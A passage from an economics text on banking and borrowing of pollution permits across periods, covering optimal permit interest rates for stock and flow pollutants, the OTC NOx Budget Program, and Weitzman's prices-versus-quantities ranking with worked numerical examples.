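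Defenders of free movement can reply that the cost savings may outweigh the extra harm, though this can't happen if the schedule is already ideal. In the example with marginal harm equal to emissions, the extra harm from departing from the ideal schedule is three times the saving, whatever discount rate firms and the planner share. But the government's schedule doesn't have to be far from ideal for the savings to be larger. If it issues 45 permits and then 55, free movement raises discounted harm by 15 and saves 52 in abatement cost, so society gains 37.

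Feng and Zhao (2006), in *Alternative intertemporal permit trading regimes with stochastic abatement costs*, find a similar condition. If banking leaves the total number of permits unchanged, it improves welfare when its "information effect" is positive and outweighs its "externality effect". Banking lets firms act on what they know about their costs and the regulator doesn't, but it also lets them ignore the harm. Uncertainty that firms and the regulator share equally gives no such advantage.

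The Acid Rain Program, with its generous Phase I, resembled the 70 and 30 row. In *Dynamic Incentives and Permit Market Equilibrium in Cap-and-Trade Regulation*, Toyama (2023) estimated a model of the programme using power plant data from 1995 to 2003, then simulated a ban on carrying permits from Phase I into Phase II. Banking between the phases lowered production and abatement costs by $325 million. It also lowered the discounted harm to health and the environment, because firms cut emissions earlier than the cap required.

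That is a counterexample to any general claim that banking sacrifices health for cheaper abatement, but not really to Kling and Rubin, whose complaint is that firms put off abatement when the starting schedule is level. Part of the saving also depended on trading costs, which their model leaves out. Toyama estimated that trading one more permit typically cost a firm about $32, when permits sold for $100 to $200, and argued that banking was especially useful because trading was so expensive.

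Toyama also simulated a constant tax set to produce the same total emissions. A constant tax gives firms the flat price that Kling and Rubin recommend for stable conditions. The cost under this tax was fairly close to the lowest that permits could have achieved without trading costs. At least in this market, then, a flat price wouldn't have been much more expensive than one that rose at the discount rate.

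### Why a cap on the total doesn't prevent peaks

With flow harm, a sudden peak in emissions can be worse than the smooth decline considered so far, and a bank of permits makes such a peak possible. Suppose firms receive 50 permits a year, emit 45 for four years, and then use all 20 banked permits in the fifth year to emit 70. Total emissions are the same as if they had emitted 50 every year, but if each year's harm is half the square of that year's emissions, total undiscounted harm rises from 6,250 to 6,500.

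Firms are also likely to use their banked permits when emissions do the most harm. In a hot summer, power stations burn more fuel to run air conditioners, and the heat and sunlight help turn nitrogen oxides into ozone. If each unit emitted in the fifth year does twice the usual harm, the peak raises total harm by 19% instead of 4%. Some increase in emissions may still be justified because cutting them is more expensive when demand is high, but firms consider only that expense, not the extra harm.

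The Ozone Transport Commission, a group of north-eastern US states, worried about this when it designed the NOx Budget Program. According to EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004), the states therefore discounted some banked permits once the region's bank passed 10% of the seasonal cap. Each firm could then use part of its banked permits at one per ton but had to hand in two per ton for the rest. In EPA's example, the cap is 300,000 tons and the bank is 35,000. The 10% threshold is 30,000, or about 86% of the bank, so a firm with 1,000 banked permits can use 860 at full value and 140 at half value, covering 930 tons in all.

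This rule penalises saving permits, whereas Kling and Rubin would reward it, because the two policies address different dangers. In a stable market with a level cap, impatient firms emit too much early, so a regulator should encourage them to wait. The states feared that firms would use a large bank of saved permits to emit heavily in a bad summer.

It's hard to tell whether the rule helped. Emissions stayed below the cap in every season from 1999 to 2002, even though the bank grew to more than 40% of a season's permits. But EPA found too many other influences to credit the rule, including the coming switch to a new programme. Firms surrendered about 26,500 permits at the two-for-one rate. Roughly 90% of these would otherwise have expired or lost their value in the switch, and the remaining 2,600 were less than 0.5% of all the permits firms surrendered from 2000 to 2002. EPA called the overall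 effect on firms minor and the practical effect "somewhat arbitrary", since firms had to surrender permits at the two-for-one rate in years when the region was already under its cap. The states had feared a rush to use banked permits, but it didn't happen, so the programme provided little evidence of whether the two-for-one rate would have stopped one.

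## The right exchange rate for stock harm, flow harm and both together

Kling and Rubin's permit interest removes firms' reason to delay abatement when harm comes from a flow. Carbon dioxide does its damage through a stock. Because the gas stays in the air for centuries, it might seem to matter little whether a firm emits a ton this year or next, which would suggest that carbon permits should exchange one for one across years.

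The exchange rate can matter as much as the savings that make firms want to bank or borrow permits. Leiby and Rubin worked out the right rate for a pollutant that does harm through its stock, its flow or both. It is zero only under fairly special conditions.

### The harm one more unit does over its lifetime

*The economics of controlling stock pollutants* (Falk and Mendelsohn, 1993) gives a planning rule that, at every date, marginal abatement cost should equal the present value of all the harm that one more unit of emissions would cause. Abatement is then a kind of investment, because firms pay for it now and the return comes over many years as a smaller stock.

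Two things shrink the future harm from a unit emitted today. The planner discounts it at the social rate ρ, and a share γ of what remains of the unit disappears each year. As Hasegawa and Salant explain, the planner in effect discounts at the sum of the two rates. If *f* stands for the present value of the unit's future harm, then

f = h₁/(1 + ρ) + h₂ × (1 − γ)/(1 + ρ)² + h₃ × (1 − γ)²/(1 + ρ)³ + …

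where h₁ is the marginal stock harm one year after the emission, h₂ the marginal stock harm two years after, and so on. If each unit in the stock does 5 of harm every year, ρ is 10% and nothing decays, *f* is 5/0.10, or 50. With a decay rate of 5%, it is 5/0.15, or about 33.

Falk and Mendelsohn looked for the best path of abatement, not for a market that could produce it. They concluded that abatement should increase as the stock builds up. For greenhouse gases, that meant moderate cuts at first and potentially much larger ones later.

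Their simulations covered 150 years, and Hasegawa and Salant point out that they put no value on harm after that. This omission lowers *f* near the end of such a program. In the example without decay, a unit emitted when only ten years of harm still count has an *f* of about 31 instead of 50. When only one year is left, *f* is 4.5, so the planner would let firms pollute almost freely. Leiby and Rubin added a final term for the harm that the remaining stock does after the program ends, until it has decayed to a harmless level.

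### From lifetime harm to a permit interest rate

If a pollutant does both kinds of harm, the efficient permit price is marginal flow harm plus *f*. The regulator's problem is that the market price still follows the rule

(1 + *r*) × p₂ = (1 + *i*) × p₁

so the price grows at roughly *i* minus *r*. The regulator has to choose *r* so that the market price grows as fast as the efficient price does.

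Take stock harm alone, and suppose for now that firms and the planner share a discount rate. A unit emitted this year does h₂ of harm next year, and 1 − γ of it is then left. The part that is left will do the same harm from then on as 1 − γ units emitted next year. Therefore

(1 + ρ) × f₁ = h₂ + (1 − γ) × f₂

The permit price should equal *f* in both years. Putting *f* into the market's rule gives

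(1 + *r*) × f₂ = h₂ + (1 − γ) × f₂

and dividing by f₂ leaves Leiby and Rubin's result:

*r* = h₂/f₂ − γ

The right permit interest rate is the ratio of current marginal stock harm to the present value of future marginal stock harm, minus the stock's decay rate. The return on a rented flat is similarly the ratio of the year's rent to the flat's price, minus the share of its value lost to wear and tear.

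If each unit does 5 of harm a year, *f* is 50 and there is no decay, *r* is 10%. A decay rate of 5% lowers *f* to 33.3, which raises the first term to 15% (5/33.3), and subtracting the 5% decay leaves *r* at 10%.

In the two-period example, one-for-one movement therefore does the same damage as under flow harm. Suppose each unit does 5 of harm in every later period, without decay, so that its lifetime harm is 50. The best emissions are again 50 in each period. As before, free movement leads firms to borrow 2.4 permits and saves them 5.4. The 2.4 units enter the air one period sooner, so each does 5 more harm. The added harm comes to 10.8 after discounting, and society loses 5.4 overall.

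The timing of emissions matters even for a long-lived gas. Emitting a unit one period sooner adds only a tenth to its lifetime harm, but a firm that puts off a unit of abatement for one period also saves only about a tenth of its cost. A regulator who lets firms act on that saving, but ignores the added harm because the gas lasts for centuries, counts only the benefit of delay.

Tarui (2002), in *Intertemporal Permit Trading for Stock Pollutants with Uncertainty*, derived a matching exchange rate for a model with two periods. In his model a unit starts to do harm in the period in which a firm emits it, and the number of second-period permits that a firm must repay for each one it borrows is

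1 + *r* = (1 + ρ) × (marginal harm in period 1 / marginal harm in period 2) + 1 − γ

If marginal harm is the same in both periods, nothing decays and ρ is 10%, the firm must repay 2.1 permits for each one it borrows. The rate is this steep because the model ends after the second period, so the earlier unit does harm in two periods and the later unit in only one. If the harm went on forever, the firm would repay 1.1 permits. A regulator who copied the formula but left out the harm after the program ends could therefore set *r* at 110% instead of 10%, which is eleven times too high.

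### When firms discount more heavily than society

The efficient price depends on ρ, because it measures harm to society. The growth of the market price depends on *i*, because firms decide when to use permits. If *i* is higher than ρ, firms are too eager to borrow, and the regulator has to offset the difference:

*r* = h/f − γ + (*i* − ρ)

Each percentage point by which the private rate exceeds the social rate adds a point to the permit interest rate. (This is exact with continuous compounding and a close approximation with yearly steps.) If ρ is 3% and *i* is 10%, *r* has to be 7 points higher than it would be if everyone used the social rate.

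The size of the gap in practice is debatable. If firms discount at the 3% to 5% that Ellerman and Montero thought right for sulphur dioxide permits, the correction could be close to zero. It is also unclear which rate should apply to abatement costs. If the money a firm spends on early abatement would otherwise have gone into investments that earn society 10%, a planner who discounts that cost at 3% understates what society gives up.

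### Four cases

The formula depends only on current marginal harm, *f*, the decay rate and the two discount rates. The table applies it to four kinds of harm, assuming abatement is necessary in every period.

| What does the harm | Efficient price over time | *r* if *i* = ρ | *r* if *i* = 10% and ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, with stable marginal harm | Flat | ρ | 10% |
| Stock, with constant marginal harm that never ends | Flat | ρ | 10% |
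| Stock, but only if a final total is exceeded, without decay | Rises at ρ | 0 | 7% |
| The same with decay, before the limit binds | Rises at about ρ + γ | −γ | 5% (if γ = 2%) |

The right exchange rate is the same in the first two rows, even though one pollutant vanishes at once and the other may last for centuries. In both cases, a unit does the same lifetime harm no matter when a firm emits it, so the price should stay constant over time. This requires the interest rate on permits to equal the firms' discount rate.

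In the third row, only total emissions matter. Current marginal harm is zero until the total reaches the limit, so h/f is zero, and with no decay *r* is also zero. This is the fixed-budget problem that Tietenberg and Rubin studied. One-for-one banking and borrowing is exactly right for it, provided that firms and society discount at the same rate. In the two-period example, firms save 5.4 and do no extra harm. Adding 10% interest would return emissions to 50 in each period and eliminate the saving.

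If society discounts at 3% and firms at 10%, the rate should be positive even with a fixed budget. In the two-period example it is 6.8%, and firms then borrow about 0.7 permits instead of 2.4.

Decay makes the rate negative, because a unit emitted early has more time to disappear before the deadline. Suppose that 10% of the stock decays each period in the two-period example, and that harm occurs only if the stock exceeds 95 at the end. Emissions of 50 in each period would leave a stock of exactly 95 (0.9 × 50 + 50). If the government issues 50 permits per period and sets *r* at −10%, a firm that borrows one permit repays only 0.9. Firms emit 55.2 in the first period and 45.3 in the second, the stock still ends at 95, and abatement costs 2,363 instead of 2,386. The limit holds because the balance in the permit accounts shrinks at the same rate as the pollutant.

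Letting firms bank and borrow permits one-for-one also works fairly well here. If the government adjusts the total number of permits to meet the same limit, the cost is 2,369, so firms get nearly three quarters of the possible saving.

The negative rate applies only until the stock reaches its limit. After that, firms can emit no more each year than decays, which is 5 units if the limit is 250 units and the decay rate is 2%. If costs are stable, the price is then flat, and *r* should jump to the discount rate. Letting firms borrow at a lower rate would then carry the stock over the limit.

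### Which case is carbon dioxide?

Carbon dioxide doesn't fit neatly into any row, partly because its marginal harm is unlikely to stay constant. A larger economy has more to lose from a hotter climate, and an extra unit may do more harm when the stock is already large. If marginal stock harm grows at a steady rate *g*, so does *f*, and the right *r* is roughly ρ − *g*. With a social rate of 3% and harm that grows by 2% a year, *r* should be about 1% before any correction for impatient firms. If harm grew by 3% a year, *r* would be about zero, and permits should move between periods one for one.

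So the answer depends on the difference between two small growth rates, neither of which anyone knows well. Falk and Mendelsohn thought the most important uncertainties in their simulations were how fast emissions and the damage function would grow, and how technical change would affect both.

Another argument brings carbon closer to the bottom two rows. Akao and Managi (2008), in *A Tradable Permit System in an Intertemporal Economy*, start from the long delay between emissions and warming. They assume that past emissions have already fixed the harm that occurs during a permit program, and that the program's own emissions affect only later generations, through the stock left at the end. The right *r* is then the rate at which an extra unit of stock grows by itself, which is zero without decay and −γ with decay. Tarui cites estimates that between 99% and 99.5% of the carbon dioxide stock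 survives from one period to the next. If the periods are years, *r* would be between −1% and −0.5%, and a firm that borrowed one permit for ten years would repay between 0.90 and 0.95 permits.

The rate can also be positive in this model. If the stock passes a threshold beyond which it causes its own growth, an extra unit today becomes more than one unit later, so early cuts should be rewarded.

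Akao and Managi seem to have changed their minds about what this means for policy. In an earlier version of the paper (2007), they suggested that permits for long-lived greenhouse gases should probably earn no interest, since the harm comes so late that its discounted value hardly depends on when firms emit. In 2008 they concluded that the interest rate for carbon permits can't be zero, because later generations suffer from the concentration of gas in the air rather than from total emissions.

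For a program of five or ten years, the difference between zero and −1% is small, but both versions rest on the doubtful assumption that everything the program emits starts to do harm on the same date. Suppose instead that each unit starts to do harm fifty years after its own emission and then does the same harm every year. A unit emitted in 2030 starts to do harm in 2080, and one emitted in 2040 starts in 2090. The first still does ten more years of harm, so the efficient price is flat and *r* should equal the discount rate. A delay therefore justifies one-for-one movement only if emitting earlier within the program doesn't bring the later harm forward.

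Many climate policies aim to stay within a limit rather than to balance costs against harm, so the last row of the table applies to them. Dietz and Venmans (2017) describe the conventional rule for such policies, under which the carbon price rises at the interest rate plus the decay rate of carbon dioxide. A permit interest rate of −γ produces this path. They also describe a challenge to the rule when the limit is on temperature. The climate responds slowly, which gives firms time to postpone abatement, so the cheapest price path starts lower, rises more slowly at first, and then climbs very fast near the end. To produce that path, the permit interest rate *r* would have to start above −γ and later fall far below it, which no constant rate can do.

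### When a pollutant does both kinds of harm

For a pollutant such as sulphur dioxide, the efficient price has two parts, and each part has its own right rate. The rate for the whole is an average of the two:

*r* = (flow share of price × flow rate) + (stock share of price × stock rate)

The flow rate is *i* minus the growth of marginal flow harm, and the stock rate is h/f − γ + (*i* − ρ), as before. The shares are fractions of the later year's price.

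Suppose the price next year should be 50, of which 30 is for flow harm and 20 is for stock harm. Marginal flow harm is stable, firms and society both discount at 10%, and the stock decays at 2% and does harm only if it exceeds a limit. The flow rate is then 10% and the stock rate is −2%. Weighting each rate by its share of the price gives an *r* of 0.6 × 10% − 0.4 × 2%, or 5.2%.

That rate will have to change, because the flow part of the price remains at 30 while the stock part grows by about 12% a year. Ten years later the stock part is about 63, and *r* should be 1.9%. After about 17 years *r* should be zero, and then negative. If a regulator allowed one-for-one movement from the start, the rate would be too low until about year 17 and too high afterwards.

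Akao and Managi looked for cases where a regulator could use a simpler rule. If marginal abatement cost is constant, the price is flat and *r* equals the market interest rate, whichever kind of harm the pollutant does. But marginal abatement cost usually rises as firms cut more, so this rule will rarely apply. They also found a rule for flow harm when a 1% rise in emissions always raises marginal harm by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 1 and the optimal level of emissions falls by 2% a year, *r* should be 2 percentage points above ρ, because each year's emissions do less harm per unit than the previous year's. For stock harm in general, they found no such rule based on harm alone, because *r* depends on *f*, which depends on the whole future.

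### Permit interest changes total emissions

Banking and borrowing permits one-for-one changes when firms emit but not their total emissions. Any other exchange rate changes both. For example, if banked permits earn 5% interest a year, a permit that a firm banks for 50 years becomes 11.5 permits.

The side effect can also be useful if the initial number of permits is wrong. Suppose uncontrolled emissions in the two-period example grow from 100 to 140, while each unit still does 50 of lifetime harm. The best emissions are 50 and 90, but a treaty has fixed the permits at 50 and 50. The table shows the net loss to society under different rules.

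| Rule | Emissions | Total | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | 50 and 50 | 100 | 727 |
| One for one | 33.3 and 66.7 | 100 | 386 |
| *r* = 10% | 31.0 and 71.0 | 101.9 | 346 |
| *r* = 50% | 26.1 and 85.8 | 111.9 | 293 |

The formula gives a rate of 10%, since the efficient price is flat at 50. But the formula assumes the government has issued the right number of permits. Here it has issued far too few, and a rate of about 50% does better, because firms that bank permits in the first period get many more to use in the second. Firms cut emissions too much in the first period, but the benefit of having more permits in total outweighs that loss.

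Banning the movement of permits between periods is the worst rule here, although it causes no loss when the right schedule is 50 and 50. Issuing 50 and 90 permits would also cause no loss, so a rate as high as 50% makes sense only when something prevents the government from issuing those amounts.

Leiby and Rubin took a negotiated, less-than-optimal path for greenhouse gas emissions and derived an exchange rate that could lower the net cost to society, allowing for how firms would respond. They used a simple numerical model to illustrate the possible gains from several banking systems. The stock-only version of their scheme roughly matches an earlier US State Department proposal for meeting American commitments under the UN climate convention.

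### Does the regulator know enough to set the rate?

To use the formula, a regulator has to know marginal harm and how fast it is changing along the best path of emissions. To find that path, the regulator also has to know the industry's marginal abatement cost. A regulator who knew all this could set the right cap for each period, as Leiby and Rubin concede. Permit interest would then add no benefit, and the regulator might set the rate wrong.

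Akao and Managi take the objection further. To set a tax, a regulator needs only the efficient price at each date, and to issue permits that expire after one period, only the efficient quantity. To set permit interest, the regulator needs the whole future path of efficient prices and interest rates, as well as the right total number of permits. In the 2007 version, they recommend short-lived permits where a pollutant may be close to a dangerous threshold, but they also note that a market in such permits may be too thin to work. On the Fox River in Wisconsin, where water pollution permits lasted five years, firms made only one trade between 1981 and 1986, though other restrictions also slowed trading.

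Akao and Managi consider whether the market could set the rate through a "permit bank" that would record each deposit in money. If a firm deposits ten permits when the price is 50, its account holds 500. At 10% interest, the account holds 550 a period later, and the firm can withdraw as many permits as that will buy. If the price is still 50, the firm gets 11 permits, so it has earned the 10% permit interest that the regulator would otherwise have had to calculate.

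A deposit earns 10% whatever happens to the permit price, so firms no longer have any reason to correct a wrong price path. Suppose the government issues 95.5 permits at the start of the two-period example, the right number for emissions of 50 and 50 at 10% interest. Firms could settle on those emissions, or they could settle on 55 in the first period at a price of 45 and 72.3 in the second at a price of 27.7. Their deposits would cover the second-period emissions and every firm would be content, but total emissions would be 127 instead of 100. Akao and Managi prove that a permit bank almost always allows a range of such outcomes, and they conclude that the regulator still has to set the rate to be sure of meeting the target.

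Leiby and Rubin's work on negotiated emissions paths suggests a different reply, that governments often don't get to choose the cap. Climate negotiators settle on quantities that their countries will accept, which may be far from the best path. If the caps are fixed and wrong, a regulator who knows roughly how wrong they are can still improve the outcome through the exchange rate, as in the treaty example. Tarui's work suggests a limit to this, since a regulator who fixes the rate and the total in advance can't adjust them to later news about the stock.

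The reply is sound as economics, but it amounts to changing the treaty through the exchange rate. In that example, the 50% rate does better than one-for-one movement only because it lets countries emit more than they agreed to. Countries that fought for a strict cap would presumably notice this, and if they wouldn't accept a looser cap, it isn't obvious why they would accept an interest rate with the same effect.

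## Whether uncertainty about costs favours banking and borrowing

Regulators usually know less about abatement costs than firms do. Firms are the first to find out when gas gets expensive, a nuclear plant closes for repairs or a new scrubber works better than expected. Banking and borrowing let them act on this knowledge by moving permits between periods. Whether society gains from this depends largely on how steeply marginal abatement cost and marginal harm rise.

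### A fixed price or a fixed quantity

Weitzman's 1974 paper, *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared these slopes for a single period in which the regulator must set either a tax or a number of permits before learning what abatement will cost. Suppose marginal abatement cost is equally likely to be 110 minus emissions or 90 minus emissions, which averages 100 minus emissions, as in the two-period example. Marginal harm is 50 when emissions are 50 and rises by *b* with each further unit. Issuing 50 permits or setting a tax of 50 is then right on average.

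With 50 permits, emissions are always 50 and the permit price is either 60 or 40. With the tax, the price is always 50, and firms emit 60 when abatement is expensive and 40 when it is cheap, which lowers the expected cost of abatement by 50. But if marginal harm rises with emissions, the ten extra units in an expensive year do more harm than the ten units avoided in a cheap one, which adds 50*b* to expected harm.

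The tax is therefore better if *b* is below 1, which is the slope of marginal abatement cost in the example. If *c* is that slope and σ² is the variance of the cost shock, Weitzman's general formula is

advantage of a fixed price = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

A shock of plus or minus 10 has a variance of 100, so with *c* equal to 1 the formula gives 50 × (1 − b).

### The slope condition for moving permits

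In *Pollution permit markets with intertemporal trading and asymmetric information* (2001), Andrew Yates and Mark Cronshaw extended the argument to permits that firms can bank and borrow. The condition has the same form, in that firms should be free to move permits between periods if marginal abatement cost is steeper than marginal harm.

The condition is easy to derive if nobody discounts and the government has issued permits so that marginal harm is the same in both periods. Suppose cost shocks make the permit price higher in one period than in the other. Each permit that firms move to the expensive period lowers the price there by *c* and raises it in the other period by *c*. Firms stop when the prices are equal, after moving *n* permits, so the original gap was 2*cn*. Moving a permit saves half of that gap on average, or *cn*, so moving all *n* permits saves *cn*².

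Harm goes up by ½*bn*² in the period that gains emissions, over and above the ordinary harm of *n* units. In the other period it falls by ½*bn*² less than the ordinary harm of *n* units. The ordinary harm cancels, so total harm rises by *bn*², and

net gain = (c − b) × n²

In the two-period example, suppose the cost shock in each period is independently plus or minus 10, and the government issues 50 permits per period. Half the time the two shocks are the same, and firms have no reason to move permits. Otherwise, the prices would be 60 and 40, so firms move 10 permits between periods, which brings both prices to 50. This saves 100 in abatement costs and adds 100*b* of harm. On average, free movement saves 50 and adds 50*b*, so it helps only if *b* is below 1.

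When marginal harm equals emissions, as in the flow-harm example, *b* is exactly 1. Firms' knowledge of their costs then gives banking and borrowing no net benefit, and any discounting produces a net loss.

### What firms know, and how long shocks last

The expected saving of 50 requires firms to know both periods' costs at the start. Feng and Zhao studied firms that know only the current shock. If shocks are independent, a firm with high costs this period expects ordinary costs next period, so it expects a price gap of 10. Firms then always move 5 permits, and the expected gain is 25 × (1 − b), half the gain with perfect foresight.

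Feng and Zhao find that banking does better when shocks are larger, and also when they are more negatively correlated over time. In the example, shocks of plus or minus 20 make firms move twice as many permits, which quadruples the gain. If firms expect a shock to reverse completely, so that a cost 10 above average now means a cost 10 below average next period, the gain is 100 × (1 − b). If they expect the same shock to continue, it is zero, because the price is equally high in both periods. Banking and borrowing can therefore help with a harsh winter or a brief fuel shortage, but not much with a permanent rise in costs, for which the total number of permits is wrong. (All of these gains turn into losses if *b* is above 1, and larger shocks then make the losses larger.)

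Discounting makes the comparison less favourable to one-for-one movement. Suppose firms and the planner both discount at 10%, and firms know only the current shock. With a permit interest rate of 10%, movement still beats a ban whenever *b* is below 1, in line with Feng and Zhao's finding. With one-for-one movement, firms also borrow because they are impatient, so movement beats a ban only when *b* is below about 0.66.

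One-for-one movement can still do better than movement with interest. When every unit does the same harm (*b* = 0) and shocks are plus or minus 10, one-for-one movement gains 21 over a ban and 10% interest gains 24. With shocks of plus or minus 20, the gains are 99 and 95. Interest makes firms respond slightly less to a shock, because they must repay more for each permit they borrow. When shocks are large and harm is flat, the loss from this weaker response exceeds the gain from correcting firms' impatience. Feng and Zhao likewise conclude that the better exchange rate depends on how shocks are related over time and on the shapes of the curves.

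### Weitzman's ranking

So far we have compared unrestricted banking and borrowing only with a ban. Weitzman (2018) added a tax to the comparison in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* and found that banking and borrowing is never the best of the three.

Weitzman's model covers one regulatory cycle of perhaps five to ten years, divided into two periods. The regulator chooses a policy at the start, knowing only how likely different costs are, and can't change it until the cycle ends. Firms know both periods' costs from the start and can bank and borrow without limit. The harm in each period depends only on that period's emissions. The marginal cost and marginal harm curves are straight lines, and their slopes are the same in both periods.

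The two-period example fits this model, with *c* equal to 1. The table shows each policy's expected gain over issuing 50 permits per period with no banking or borrowing. The last column, which isn't part of Weitzman's model, shows the results when firms know only the current shock.

| Slope of marginal harm (*b*) | Tax of 50 | Free movement, firms know both shocks | Free movement, firms know only the current shock |
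|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −100 | −50 | −25 |

If marginal harm is flatter than marginal abatement cost, the tax is best and fixed permits are worst. If it is steeper, the order is reversed. Free movement comes second either way. Weitzman offers an explanation that he admits is "not rock-solid". Free movement is like a tax in that firms face one price across both periods, and like a cap in that total emissions are fixed. The regulator would do better with a real tax if the tax-like half is an advantage, and with fixed emissions in each period if it is a drawback.

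Weitzman argues that perfect foresight favours banking, which makes it more striking that banking doesn't come first. But foresight favours banking only in the top half of the table. When *b* is 2, foresight doubles the loss, because firms that know more move more permits and do more harm. Free movement comes second in both columns, so the ranking doesn't depend on foresight.

The result does depend on some other assumptions, including that the fixed schedule is the best available. If the government issues 70 and 30 permits when 50 and 50 would be right, free movement gains 450 + 350*b* over a ban, so it beats the ban no matter how steep marginal harm is. The regulator in Weitzman's model makes only unavoidable errors about costs.

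Another assumption is that shocks to costs and shocks to harm are unrelated. Hot weather can raise both, as it does with smog. Suppose a hot period raises marginal abatement cost and marginal harm by 10, and a cool one lowers both by 10. Free movement still saves 50, but it adds 100 + 50*b* of harm because firms shift emissions into the hot period. It is therefore worse than a ban even when *b* is zero, and a tax is worse still.

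Weitzman softened the claim for publication. He added "Can" to the title, making it *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman 2020), and wrote in the abstract that the usual enthusiasm for banking "can be misleading", whereas in the earlier abstract he wrote that it is. The main result and the assumption of foresight are the same.

Heutel (2018), in *Bankable Prices*, rebuilt the model and got the same ranking as long as the regulator never learns the shocks. If the regulator can see the first period's shocks and adjust the second period's permits, unrestricted banking and borrowing gains an extra advantage and can do better than a ban even when marginal harm is the steeper curve. Heutel also points out that a tax could allow flexibility over time if the government let firms choose which period's rate to pay on their emissions. When the regulator can't revise the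 policy, this is no better than an ordinary tax, because the best tax is the same in both periods.

Banking is useful even where Weitzman's ranking holds, because many governments will accept a cap but not a tax, and a cap with banking and borrowing is better than one without if marginal harm is fairly flat. Weitzman also suggests that free movement could be a compromise for a regulator who doesn't know which curve is steeper. If *b* could be either 0 or 2, a tax or fixed permits could each turn out to be 100 worse than the best policy, while free movement would be at most 50 worse.

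### When only the total matters

The ranking also changes if harm comes from a stock. Gerlagh and Heijmans (2021), in *Regulating Stock Externalities*, trace Weitzman's result to his assumption that harm comes from a flow. In their model, harm occurs only at the end and depends on total emissions, and firms learn each period's costs as the period begins. Letting firms move permits freely between periods then always beats fixing the number of permits for each period. Firms could still emit 50 and 50, and any other split they choose lowers their expected costs without changing total emissions or harm.

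Suppose that in the two-period example, marginal harm is 50 when total emissions are 100 and rises by *b* with each additional unit. Free movement gains 50 if firms know both shocks, or 25 if they know only the current one, whatever the value of *b*. A tax saves 100 in abatement costs but lets total emissions vary, which adds 100*b* of harm. Free movement is therefore the best of the three policies when *b* is above 0.5 if firms know both shocks, or above 0.75 if they know only the current one.

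Weitzman acknowledged in a footnote that free banking and borrowing beats fixed permits in this case and can also beat a tax. But he argued that this makes little practical difference for carbon dioxide, because marginal harm is so flat over five or ten years that a tax beats both kinds of permit. The remaining disagreement is about how flat the marginal harm curve is, which is a question of fact rather than theory.

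### Why stock harm looks flat over a short period

Newell and Pizer give the fullest answer in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (1998; journal version 2003). They compared a tax with fixed permits, without banking, for greenhouse gases. They put the world's emissions at 5 billion tons of carbon a year and the stock above its natural level at 170 billion tons, or 34 years' worth of emissions. Cutting one year's emissions by a fifth would shrink that stock by only 0.6%, so it would hardly change the harm done by one more ton, but it would greatly raise the cost of cutting another ton.

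In Newell and Pizer's estimates, a cut of 1 billion tons raises marginal abatement cost by $160 a ton. It lowers a ton's marginal harm in the first year by less than a tenth of a cent. But a ton stays in the air for a long time, so this small change has to be added up over later years. With *g* for the yearly growth in the slope of marginal harm, the slope has to be multiplied by

(1 + ρ) / [(1 + ρ) − (1 − γ)² × (1 + g)]

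They use a discount rate of 5%, a decay rate of 0.83% and growth of 2.5%, which makes this factor about 25. A cut of 1 billion tons therefore lowers a ton's lifetime marginal harm by about 2 cents, against the $160 rise in marginal cost. (If the decay rate is 100%, the factor is 1, and the rule is the same as Weitzman's for a flow.)

Marginal harm would have to be about 7,300 times steeper than Newell and Pizer estimate for fixed permits to do as well as a tax in a single year. The tax's expected advantage in that year is $520 million, while the best fixed quantity is worth only $225 million more than no policy.

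The gap shrinks if the government commits to one policy for longer. Marginal harm would have to be 1,200 times steeper for permits to match a tax over ten years, and 360 times steeper over forty. This is partly because Newell and Pizer expect marginal harm to get steeper as the economy grows, and abatement costs to get flatter as technology improves. It is also because they assume that cost shocks persist, with a correlation of 0.8 between one year's shock and the next. Under a tax, emissions that are too high one year will therefore probably be too high the next, and the errors accumulate in the stock.

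The table compares a tax with a fixed cap to show how much persistence can matter. It gives the expected saving in abatement cost and the expected extra harm under the tax, assuming that harm depends on total emissions at the end of the program, that marginal harm rises by 0.05 with each unit of the total, and that the tax stays at 50 throughout.

| Length of program | Saving from the tax | Extra harm if shocks are independent | Extra harm if one shock lasts throughout |
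|---|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 500 | 25 | 250 |
| 30 periods | 1,500 | 75 | 2,250 |

With a permanent shock, the saving grows in proportion to the length of the program, but the extra harm grows with its square, so after 20 periods the cap is better. Banking wouldn't change the comparison, because a permanent shock leaves firms with no price gap to exploit. A flat curve over one year is therefore not enough to justify a tax that stays in place for decades, though on Newell and Pizer's estimates the tax is still better by a wide margin after forty years.

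Estimates of climate harm are open to dispute, so Newell and Pizer add an argument that doesn't depend on them. They assume that marginal harm rises in a straight line from zero at the natural stock. If that line were steep enough to justify fixed permits over twenty years, marginal harm at today's stock would already be so high that the best policy would be to stop emitting carbon dioxide at once. They also tried 29,196 combinations of assumptions, including stocks and growth rates that might suit other pollutants. A tax was better whenever the best policy was to cut emissions by less than about 40%, unless the stock was under 20 times the yearly flow or the slopes of harm and cost were diverging by more than 10% a year. The Kyoto Protocol, which set fixed quantities, required cuts of roughly 5% of forecast global emissions. Newell and Pizer conclude that such a modest target is inconsistent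 with using fixed quantities.

The argument is clever, but it depends heavily on its straight-line assumption about harm. If marginal harm is low today and rises sharply at some higher stock, a government could reasonably want small cuts now and a strict limit later.

### When a threshold makes the curve steep

Newell and Pizer consider this possibility, with melting polar ice as their example. A threshold decades away has little effect on the choice of policy today, because some of this year's excess emissions will have decayed by then and the planner discounts the harm from the rest. They suggest that a government could use a tax while the threshold is distant and switch to fixed quantities later. If the threshold is close, the government should fix quantities now.

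The case for banking and borrowing also depends on whether the threshold applies to the stock or to the rate of emission. Suppose that in the two-period example every unit does 50 of harm, and crossing a threshold adds further harm of *H*. Firms know both shocks in advance.

If the extra harm occurs when total emissions exceed 105, free movement never causes it, because the total is always 100. Firms save 50 on average. Under a tax of 50, total emissions reach 120 a quarter of the time, when costs are high in both periods. The tax saves 100 but adds *H*/4 of expected harm, so free movement is better if *H* is above 200.

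If the extra harm *H* occurs when emissions exceed 55 in either period, free movement of permits between periods raises expected harm by *H*/2, because half the time the shocks differ and firms emit 60 in one period and 40 in the other. Free movement still saves firms 50 on average, so the government should forbid it if *H* is above 100.

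## How uncertain rules shape the bank, and whether regulators should adjust supply

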